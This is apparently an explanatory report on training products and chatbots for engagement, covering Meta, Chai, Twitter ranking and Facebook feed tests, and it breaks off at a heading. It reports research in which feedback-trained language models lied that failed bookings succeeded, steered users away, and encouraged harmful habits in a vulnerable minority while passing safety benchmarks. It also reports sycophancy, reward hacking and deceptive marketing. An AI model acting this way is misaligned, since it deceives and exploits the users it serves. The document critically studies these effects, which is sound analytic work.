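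The risk from AdLlama was limited because an advertiser had to select each text before anyone saw it, and Meta trained the model only once, on old human-written ads. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system at the Chinese shopping site Taobao that already does something similar. It writes suggested searches for the home page, and reinforcement learning updates it every day with rewards based on click-through rate. In a ten-day test, the daily updates increased clicks. A 30-day test of the whole system showed 10.3% more orders and 3.7% more users returning within a week. Daily training leaves little time to notice bad behavior in the model before the next update builds on it.

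### Training a chatbot on heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained versions of Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. Users give hearts to about 0.1% of replies, so the team built a million-example dataset in which 10% of replies had a heart, and trained a reward model on it to predict them.

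The team then trained three versions of the assistant. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per group, the version with a hearts weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and the version with 0.3 received 28% more. The 0.3 version had a more cheerful tone, and its largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

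But the version with the most hearts had also learned to say goodbye more often, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies with the word were twice as likely as average to get one. In some conversations the assistant said goodbye at every turn while the user was still typing. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Per million replies, the training produced about 280 extra hearts and about 21,000 extra replies containing "bye". The average helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the milder version.

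The reward model also penalised some proper refusals, because people seldom give a heart to any refusal. Han and colleagues tried to filter these cases from the training data, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. They judged that the milder version struck a healthy balance, although the other version would have won a test that counted only hearts.

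### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Meta also lets people create and chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind these characters, eight of which Meta released after the public launch in July 2024. The stated goal was to increase engagement. For each version, the team collected recent conversations, updated its reward models, trained a new chatbot and tested it on users.

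Paid annotators read a conversation and chose the more engaging of two possible replies. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and its score served as the main reward in reinforcement learning. These predictions went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on data up to November 2024 correctly predicted the annotators' choices in only 55% of the live-chat comparisons in a late-December batch. Retraining with the new data raised this to 67%. In one test, training the chatbot itself on prompts from the latest version's users led to 10.6% more engagement depth than training on older prompts.

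The team built other models to predict what users would do after a reply, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used these two predictions to select training data. For each prompt, a model wrote several replies and the prediction models ranked them. If the top-ranked reply was good enough, the team trained the next chatbot to imitate it.

Meta kept these predictions out of the reinforcement learning because they were too easy to exploit. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when compliments and good wishes are common, which Nie and colleagues link to the sycophancy problem in ChatGPT. Leaving the predictions out was sensible, but engagement still shaped the model because the annotators chose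 engaging replies, the predictions favoured training examples that kept people talking, and the live tests measured use.

### Breadth, depth and the results

Each live test lasted seven days and typically gave about 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one. Nie and colleagues define two success metrics:

- Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active. Someone who chats on three days out of seven counts as 3/7, and someone who never chats counts as zero.
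- Engagement depth is the total amount of use, such as messages sent, divided by the number of users who were active at all.

Depth can rise without most people changing their behaviour. Suppose 100 active users each send 20 messages a week. If one of them starts sending 400 and the rest don't change, the average rises 19% to 23.8, which is about as large as the best result Meta reported. A version that drove away casual users would also raise depth, because they would drop out of the average, but breadth would fall.

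The table shows the lift of each of the eight released versions over the version then in use. The last two columns give the reward model's win rate, the share of prompts for which it scored the new version's reply above the old one's. Internal prompts came from staff and paid testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
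| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues' figures show that six of the eight versions improved both measures. They count seven, including version 8, although breadth fell slightly with that version, by less than the margin of error. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) improved both measures by more than the margin of error. Not all of the gains came from better conversation. Nie and colleagues say version 10 increased engagement mainly because its characters began sending pictures without being asked.

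### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 looked like the best model yet on user prompts, where the reward model scored its replies higher 70.7% of the time. On internal prompts, however, its win rate was only 43.7%, and in the live test breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had overfitted to the reward model. Training had pushed it towards replies unlike those the annotators had compared, so a high score no longer meant that people would find a reply engaging.

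Meta responded by setting a limit on win rates, which should stay below 65% and ideally around 60%. It also treats a wide gap between the results on user and internal prompts as a warning. The limit is needed because a very high score can mean that training has exploited a flaw in the scoring.

The evidence for a limit of 65% in particular is thin. It rests mainly on the failure of version 12, whose loss of depth could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5.6%. Version 11 had a win rate of 66.5% and was one of the most successful versions. Nie and colleagues write that the versions after 12 kept to the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user prompts and also did well. (It did meet the looser 70% ceiling they mention elsewhere.) The gap between the two sets of prompts separates the failure from the successes more clearly. It was 27 percentage points for version 12 and at most 11 for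 any other version.

The limit is meant to catch a chatbot whose scores go up while people use it less, so it protects engagement rather than users. If a new version led some users to stay up until three in the morning talking to a character, its win rate could be a moderate 60% while breadth and depth both rose, and every check designed after version 12 would show a success. Even a perfect reward model for engagement would not help, because it would predict how much people use the product, and nobody would have measured whether that use was good for them.

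### Safety screening and missing user outcomes

Meta does screen the characters for safety. Automatic classifiers check new characters, changes to existing ones, and the messages they exchange with users. The system rejects any new character that fails a required rule, and people review uncertain cases and characters that users report. The system also blocks unsafe prompts and replies during conversations. Meta releases a new model only after it passes automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Other filters remove unsafe conversations and identifying details from the training data.

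These checks usefully limit what the engagement training can produce. But as Nie and colleagues describe them, they screen for forbidden content, and harm can build up over many messages that are each acceptable. A character that says it misses the user and asks them to stay a little longer may break no rule on any one evening. The paper's full table of results reports how often each version wrongly refused a harmless request, but not how often it broke a safety rule.

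Nie and colleagues say the product centres on entertainment, social connection and wellbeing, but the only user outcomes they report are the two engagement metrics. They also measured features of the replies, including the share with a positive tone, which rose from about 47% in the first version to 63% in the eighth. A cheerful reply doesn't show that the person reading it felt better. The paper does not report users' mood, loneliness, sleep, contact with other people or regret about time spent, and it does not break down the engagement gains by age or by how heavily people already used the characters.

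One of the quality measures could work against users in some cases. The team tried to reduce "preachy" replies, meaning those that moralise or lecture. Most users probably welcome this, but a judge who sees only one reply might also find it preachy when a character tells someone to go to bed, or to ring a friend instead of typing to it.

### Chai and the companion apps

Most makers of companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters, have published little about how they train their models. Nie and colleagues call the methods of Character.AI and Replika opaque. Chai, a smaller competitor, has been more open.

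In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues used a set of 50 million partial conversations from the Chai app to train a reward model. In the simplest version of their method, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back, and the reward model learned to predict whether the user would. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N sampling, leaves the writing model unchanged, but the effect on the user is much like talking to a model trained for engagement, because the selection happens at every message.

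The team tried different targets for the reward model and compared each, over thirty days, with a system that had no reward model. Retention is the share of new users still active on day 30, and a retry is a request for a different reply.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
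| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The replies that prolonged conversations most were different from those that were best at bringing people back a month later. Even a company that cares only about retention therefore has a reason not to train for conversation length alone. Users who retry a reply are mildly complaining about it, so training the model to avoid retries probably removes replies that users dislike. In other tests, conversation length rose by as much as 70%.

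Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find the replies captivating will talk for longer and come back more often. Under this assumption, a user who returns and regrets it still counts as a success. Apart from star ratings and retries, every outcome in the paper measures how much people use the chatbot. Chai's later paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), defines engagement as the average time spent per visiting user, and Chai Research's *Applied Research* page lists "monetization and engagement" as the metrics that improve when its AI does.

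Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, gave more detail in an interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*. The app had 1.4 million daily active users, and a typical session lasted 90 minutes, with about 150 messages. By then the app drafted 16 replies to each message, and Beauchamp said a simple starting point for the reward model was to predict whether the user would respond. He also knew that ratings can mislead. He said he could make any model 20% funnier by training it to swear, because users find swearing funny, but he questioned whether such a gain was more than superficial.

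Beauchamp believes the app is good for people. He told Latent Space that users with depression or eating disorders say it helps them, and that chatting doesn't leave people with the remorse they feel after scrolling through videos for forty minutes. Some users surely benefit, but people who write in to thank a company are not a random sample. Chai could test the claim by asking users in both groups of an A/B test how they feel after a month.

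Chai used to wait 30 days to compare retention between models. It now has about 5,000 users rate each new model, which takes around three hours and lets a handful of researchers try at least 100 models a week. A three-hour test can show which model users find more entertaining at the time, but not how it affects their sleep, friendships or mood over the following month.

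## Why the winning variant can be worse for users

A banner can win extra clicks because it explains the Spanish course more clearly or because its button looks like a link to a free lesson, and a team that goes by clicks will accept either. Whether its tests are good for users depends on whether the variants differ more in how clear they are or in how misleading they are.

### A model of value and pull

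Suppose a variant gets V + H more clicks than the current banner. V, or value, is the extra clicks from people who get something they want. H, or pull, is the extra clicks that bring the user nothing, perhaps because the button was misleading or the wording made people anxious. Compared with the current banner, the variant's overall effect on users is V − cH, where c is the harm from one pull click divided by the benefit from one value click. If c is 0, pull clicks are harmless. If c is 0.5, two of them cancel the benefit of one value click. If people end up with a yearly subscription they thought was free, c could be well above 1.

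Suppose V and H vary independently from one variant to the next, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero. The team tests n variants and keeps the one with the most engagement. The winner's expected effect on users is

m(n) × (var V − c × var H)/√(var V + var H)

Here var V and var H are the variances of value and pull among the variants. The expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution is m(n), which is 1.87 for 20 variants and 3.24 for 1,000.

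The formula multiplies the winner's expected engagement by the average effect on users per unit of that engagement. Engagement has a standard deviation of √(var V + var H), so the best of n variants has an expected engagement of m(n) times that. On average, value makes up a share var V/(var V + var H) of the winner's engagement and pull makes up the rest, because the part that varies more accounts for more of any unusually high total. The average effect per unit is therefore (var V − c × var H)/(var V + var H).

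Suppose a test compares 20 banners, and one unit is one extra click per thousand views. If value and pull both have a variance of 1, the winner's expected effect on users is 1.32(1 − c). Testing then helps users as long as c is below 1, meaning a unit of pull does less harm than a unit of value does good. If the variance of pull is 4 instead, the expected effect is 0.84(1 − 4c), and testing harms users once c exceeds 0.25. In general, testing harms users when c exceeds the variance of value divided by the variance of pull (var V/var H).

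The company's figures look better in the second case, where the winner gains about 4.2 clicks per thousand views, compared with 2.6 in the first. If the current banner gets 20 clicks per thousand, those are lifts of 21% and 13%. But about 3.3 of the 4.2 extra clicks come from pull.

The next table sets c at 0.5 and changes the number of variants.

| Variants tested | m(n) | Effect on users, var H = 1 | Effect on users, var H = 4 |
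|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | +0.41 | −0.52 |
| 20 | 1.87 | +0.66 | −0.84 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +0.89 | −1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +1.15 | −1.45 |

Testing more variants makes a programme's effect larger, whether that effect is good or bad, because n changes only the size of m(n) and never the sign of the result. The effect grows slowly, increasing by about three quarters when the number of variants goes from 20 to 1,000.

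A good filter therefore reduces harm more than a shorter list does. In the right-hand column, cutting the list from 1,000 variants to 20 still leaves users worse off. With 20 variants, a filter that removed the most misleading ones and cut the variance of pull from 4 to 1 would turn a loss of 0.84 into a gain of 0.66.

The variances depend on what the team is testing. If the variants are different lesson designs, some will teach much better than others, so value probably varies a lot. If a language model has written a hundred headlines for one course at one price, every buyer gets the same product. A clearer headline still helps people decide, but much of the remaining difference in clicks has to come from how persuasive each headline is. Mature products are also at risk, because once a team has fixed the obvious faults, few changes add much value.

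### What the model assumes

The formula leaves out chance variation in the clicks, and this variation produces false winners. Including it adds a third variance under the square root, which shrinks the benefit and the harm alike but doesn't change the sign. The formula also assumes that the average variant is as good as the current version. If the language model's drafts are worse on average, the winner's expected effect drops by the same amount.

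The assumption that value and pull are independent matters more. They might rise together, since a lively headline can be both more tempting and more pleasant to read. With var V = 1, var H = 4 and a correlation of 0.5, testing harms users on average once c exceeds 0.4, instead of 0.25. Value might also fall as pull rises, because a false countdown takes up space that could have been used to tell readers what the course contains. With the same variances and a correlation of −0.5, testing harms users on average at any c above zero.

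The bell curve may be the least realistic assumption, because it makes extreme variants very rare and tricks don't have to follow it. Suppose honest headlines differ only in value, with a standard deviation of 1, and one headline in forty is a trick that always wins the test and leaves users worse off by 2 units. With five headlines, there is seldom a trick among them, and the winner's expected effect is +0.79. With 20 it falls to +0.33, and with 100 it is −1.64. Here a longer list does change the sign. A company could run small tests for years with good results for users, then start generating variants by the hundred and do harm without changing its rules.

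The model also uses the same value of c for everyone, even though a misleading button barely affects some people and leaves others with a subscription they can't afford. The model doesn't explain why people would keep clicking on things that do them no good.

### Impulses and considered preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, starts with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them, and the host has to decide whether to refill the bowl. The host can't tell from how fast the chips disappear whether the guest loves them or is hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach.

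Kleinberg and colleagues model a person scrolling through videos or posts as having two selves. The impulsive self (system 1) reacts to each item as it comes. The considered self (system 2) looks ahead and decides whether to open the app, and its preferences are treated as what the person actually wants. The model also assumes that the platform wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Any harm in the model therefore comes from the platform misreading users' behaviour, not from a profit motive.

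Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self.
- W is what the person could get from spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the person goes on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

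A session has two phases. The considered self gets value from the first 1/(1 − q) items on average. It is then ready to leave, but the impulsive self keeps the person there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W in lost time. The expected session length and net benefit are

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Both q and p make sessions longer, but when v is greater than W, they have opposite effects on the person's benefit. The table shows this for v = 1.2 and W = 1.

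| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 1.0 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.67 | 12 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 (the person stays away) | 0 |
| More interesting | 0.917 | 0 | 12 | 2.4 |

If a change lengthens sessions from 10 items to 12, the platform can't tell whether the change raised the benefit to users from 2.0 to 2.4 or reduced it to zero. Either change would win an A/B test on session length. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, session length rises steadily until people suddenly quit, which may be why some heavy users delete their accounts.

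Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, a case Kleinberg and colleagues consider. Suppose that v rises by 0.4 as p goes from 0 to 1. The net benefit then rises from 2.0 to 3.0 as sessions grow from 10 items to 11, but falls to zero by the time they reach about 15. Session length alone doesn't show where the benefit starts to fall.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for users, it must either leave people wanting more, hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item, or both. The second happens when someone has to watch five poor videos to learn how to connect a pair of earphones because no good one came up. A team can look for both patterns. For example, a chatbot's conversations may get longer because users have to repeat their questions, not because they feel compelled to keep talking.

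The model is theoretical, and it optimistically assumes that the considered self foresees what the impulsive self will do and stays away whenever a visit would leave the person worse off on average. Many people misjudge this. A reminder that arrives at eleven at night also appeals to impulse before the considered self has decided anything. The considered self may not always be right, either. People sometimes regret an evening of silly videos because they think they ought to, even though it was the rest they needed.

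### How an average can hide severe harm

The conflict between the two selves differs from person to person. Kleinberg and colleagues note that some people have trouble resisting nuts and others don't. A variant can therefore suit most users but badly hurt a few.

Suppose a new reminder lowers wellbeing by half a standard deviation for 2% of learners, perhaps people who already sleep badly and now stay up to protect a streak. If nobody else is affected, the average falls by 0.01 standard deviations, and by the sample-size rule for surveys, detecting that drop would take 160,000 answers per group. If the other 98% each gain 0.02 standard deviations, the average rises, so even a perfect measurement of average wellbeing would favour the reminder.

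The same harm is easy to detect if the company knows in advance which trait to look for, but that is difficult to know. Among the people affected, a drop of half a standard deviation takes only 64 answers per group to detect. A random sample would need about 3,200 answers per group to include 64 such people, which is still a fiftieth of 160,000.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

A social media feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement makes the same kind of choice as an A/B test, with thousands of posts as the variants. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, checked whether users wanted the posts that were chosen. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who took part in 1,730 sessions. In each session they collected the first ten tweets each from the participant's engagement-ranked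 feed and a chronological feed of the accounts the participant followed. They then asked the participant about every tweet, in random order.

The engagement ranking favoured angry and hostile tweets. Of the political tweets it selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. After reading the selected tweets, people felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. They also felt angrier (0.27), more anxious (0.12) and happier (0.12).

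Milli and colleagues also asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, people slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, so a single average for the whole feed would have shown a small success. Among political tweets, however, people liked the engagement-ranked ones less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The model of value and pull would predict this difference if pull varies more among political tweets than among the rest.

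Ranking tweets by what people say they want has drawbacks too. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets from each session and re-ranked them by the person's own answers. The new top ten contained less anger and hostility, and made people happier. But hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained. Fewer tweets came from political opponents, whereas the engagement ranking had shown people more of their opponents' tweets than the chronological feed did (16% of political tweets, compared with 11%). A feed built on stated preferences could leave people more comfortable and less aware of what the other side thinks. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, this problem largely went away and the feed satisfied people's preferences just as well.

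The re-ranking used only about 20 tweets, half of them included because of their predicted engagement, so a platform with millions of candidates might get different results. The participants were younger than American adults in general and more likely to be Democrats. The study also recorded reactions to individual tweets, and brief anger at a tweet may have no effect a week later. Experiments on whole feeds over weeks or months are better evidence of lasting effects.

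### Chatbots that learn whom to exploit

Unlike a feed, which can only select from posts people have already written, a chatbot can write something new for each user, so training it on engagement can teach it to treat people differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the model on both.

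In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight, a table or a ticket, and the booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of it, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In another setting, users brought personal problems such as gambling, drinking or violent impulses. Some simulated users rewarded encouragement, and the model learned to give it. It told a simulated pharmacist with a gambling habit that taking medicines from work to sell was "more like a temporary loan".

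Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the personal-problems setting reward harmful encouragement. The other 98% preferred sound advice, so encouraging everyone would have earned poor ratings. The model learned to encourage the 2% and give the rest sound advice. It identified the 2% from short user profiles, like those a chatbot's memory might hold, which described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

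The model could also target vulnerable users when their profiles were less revealing. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, Williams and colleagues made favourite colour the only difference between the two groups' profiles, and the model learned to exploit the users who liked red. When they removed that difference too, the model used the conversation itself to tell the groups apart, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

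Standard safety tests missed the problem because they contained nothing to set off the behaviour. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved benchmark scores but had little effect on the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model instead more often steered users away from booking, which is harder to catch.

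The experiment's design limits what it proves. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would. The booking tool also failed every time. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both points and argue that a small minority of such users is enough. The experiment does show that if such a minority exists, a model can learn to find them through ordinary training, even if nobody intends it. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, also learned harmful behaviour.

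Meta's assistant learned from users' heart reactions to say goodbye too often, so optimizing for user feedback can produce unwanted behavior outside simulations. No published experiment with real users has looked for models that learn to target a vulnerable minority, and deliberately creating such a model for an experiment would be hard to justify.

### Competing for simulated customers, voters and readers

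*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines whether models become less honest when developers train them to win an audience. Its summary reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and that a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

The experiments used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon listings, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. They were instructed to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the majority's choices. A second, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's reasons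 for choosing. GPT-4o then checked new messages against the source material.

The sales and engagement figures are win rates. A "6.3% increase in sales" means that simulated customers, who made no purchases, preferred the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time instead of 50%. The table gives the share of messages with a problem before and after training.

| Task and problem | Model and method | Win rate | Before | After |
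|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen, choices only | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
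| Social media, disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The summary's 6.3-point gain in sales and 14.0% rise in misrepresentation come from different training methods. The version of Llama with the sales gain misrepresented products only 5.7% more often than before training, in relative terms. The 14.0% rise comes from the text-feedback version and amounts to about 27 pitches in 1,024 instead of 23. Even that small difference is doubtful, because El and Zou ran the checking model three times, and in two of those runs it flagged the same share of pitches before and after training. For elections, the summary's gain in votes comes from Llama, while its rise in disinformation comes from Qwen.

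The social media result for Qwen is much stronger. Posts with disinformation rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 49, and all three runs gave similar results. But Llama's disinformation fell with both training methods while its win rate went up. In the sales task, Qwen misrepresented products more often with almost no gain in its win rate, so the audience's preferences can't fully explain the change. Part of it may be a side effect of training on the models' own output.

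The errors were often small inventions. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. A pitch for a watch case said it was made of silicone, which the product listing didn't mention. Such details make a message more vivid. A simulated reader can't check them, but a real customer could return a case that turned out to be plastic.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with a different simulated audience, which they described by age, income and similar traits instead of by life story. Populist language in campaign statements rose again, by 19% on average, and misrepresentation in sales rose by 18%. Disinformation in the election task, which had risen by 25% in the original experiments, didn't change on average. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media, which had risen by 22%, fell slightly. Which problems appear therefore depends partly on which simulated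 audience is judging.

They also showed real people pairs of product descriptions written by Llama before and after training. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the persuasive gains carry over to human readers. It is much weaker evidence about honesty, because the participants weren't spending money, had no product to compare with the description, and never found out whether it was accurate.

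### How far simulated audiences can be trusted

Several studies from 2026 compare simulated audiences with real behaviour. None repeats El and Zou's training, but they help show how reliable such results are.

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used headline tests from the news site Upworthy, which randomly assigned readers to different headlines for the same article between 2013 and 2015. They tested models on 2,892 pairs with a clear winner. When simply asked which headline a reader would click, a Qwen model with eight billion parameters picked the winner 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Anthropic's far larger Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.1% of the time. When Jung and An trained the small model on click data from earlier tests, its accuracy rose to 86.5%.

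The untrained model also made a consistent error: it tended to favor headlines with a question mark, which real readers clicked less often. A developer who trained a writing model against such a simulated audience would get more of these headlines, and therefore fewer clicks. But the jump to 86.5% means a company with its own click data can predict its readers' behavior far better than El and Zou's simulation could. Jung and An point out that readers may dislike clickbait and still click on it, so a model that predicts clicks this well will presumably have learned both what attracts people and what they value.

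Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, tried to reproduce 67 past marketing tests at Amazon. For each test, they built 1,000 simulated customers, each based on a real person who had taken part. The simulation predicted the direction of the result correctly 70% of the time. Always predicting a gain would have been right 57% of the time, and the real tests are so noisy that a repeat would agree with the original only 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence that the simulation can predict results. The simulated effects were also several times larger than the typical real effect. Adjusting the predictions to real past behaviour removed most of this excess in the 16 tests where they tried it.

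*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) is the most relevant study for sales. It uses 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a confirmed payment. At several points in each conversation, a language model predicted the customer's next reply, and Chen compared it with the real one. The simulation was accurate for customers who went on to buy. Among those who didn't, 25.1% of the real replies showed resistance, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. Real customers said they were busy and stopped answering, while simulated ones asked about the price.

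Telling the simulated customers that they were free to lose interest didn't solve the problem, because they then lost interest in the wrong conversations. After a sales pitch, simulated customers were still considering the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones. Pressure therefore looks more effective in simulation than it is. If the same holds for El and Zou's audience, their training may have rewarded pushy or exaggerated messages that real customers would have rejected. The size of this bias in El and Zou's experiments is unknown, because Chen studied one service in one language, and a matchmaking conversation is very different from choosing between two product descriptions.

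These errors can make simulated results too reassuring as well as too alarming. A simulated customer is too patient with a salesperson, but it also has no insomnia, debts or loneliness for a message to exploit unless a researcher adds them. A model trained on real behaviour could learn to exploit weaknesses that no simulation includes.

### A sales agent with limits on what it can say

Some evidence from real shoppers suggests that training for sales doesn't have to produce dishonesty. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a randomised trial of Javo, a chatbot that sells products and bookings, on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors. The developers trained it partly on pairs of replies from real commercial conversations, favouring the reply that came before progress towards a purchase. On the 85 sites that took orders or bookings directly, revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher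 with Javo than with no chatbot (plausible range 5.1% to 14.9%).

The usual signs of misled customers didn't get worse. The return rate was 4.0% with Javo and 4.1% without, and complaints were 0.18 and 0.20 per thousand visitors. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and pressure tactics such as false urgency in 0.01%. A general-purpose model in the same role made unsupported claims in 0.56% of its messages. But Tannenbaum is chief executive of the company that sells Javo. The trial had no public registration or independent statistical review, and many of the websites came through the company's own network. Return and complaint figures would also exclude customers who regretted a purchase but kept it without complaining.

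An earlier field experiment supports the same conclusion. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) found that a chatbot answering shoppers' questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service. It found no significant difference in sales between the chatbot and human staff. Answering a question about delivery or size is nearly all value and very little pull, so under the model we would expect a good result for shoppers.

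Javo had more opportunity to mislead. To prevent this, its developers added 34,000 training examples that taught it not to invent claims or discounts, and a filter that checked prices, discounts and policy statements before customers saw them. Tannenbaum also used simulated customers to test a version trained without those examples. It scored slightly higher on sales than the full version, 7.13 out of 10 compared with 7.01, but the gap is small enough to be chance. On a separate test of following a shop's policies while handling customers' requests, it succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 73% for the full version.

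## Tests of social media feeds at Facebook, Instagram and TikTok

Large social media companies seldom publish figures on complaints or regret like those from the Javo trial. Much of what outsiders know about their tests comes from leaked documents, interviews with staff and lawsuits. These sources probably overrepresent the tests that went badly. Internal memos are good evidence of what a team measured, although a reporter or lawyer has usually chosen which sentences to quote. Former employees testify under oath, but from memory. Lawsuits and politicians' letters also contain the conclusions of people arguing a case.

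These companies were testing feed rankings and product features, not generated text. They still had to decide what to do when a change that seemed better for users reduced engagement.

### Facebook's 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed, the stream of posts users see when they open the app, would begin to favour contact with friends and family over videos and articles from publishers. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for wellbeing than interacting with other people, and predicted that time spent on Facebook would fall.

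In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal article, Hagey and Horwitz found a second motive in internal documents, which was staff's fear that users might eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer personal posts for years.

Facebook's new success metric, meaningful social interactions or MSI, gave points for each response to a post:

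| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before those adjustments, a holiday photo with 200 likes and 5 significant comments would earn 350 points, while a quarrel with 20 likes and 60 significant comments would earn 1,820. The weights were the same for grateful and furious comments.

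In tests from August 2018, the change reduced the time people spent on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Facebook accepted the drop in time spent because it considered these other engagement metrics more important.

According to one memo, posts from close contacts were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and people found them more meaningful. But Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many users felt that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

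### How publishers and parties adapted

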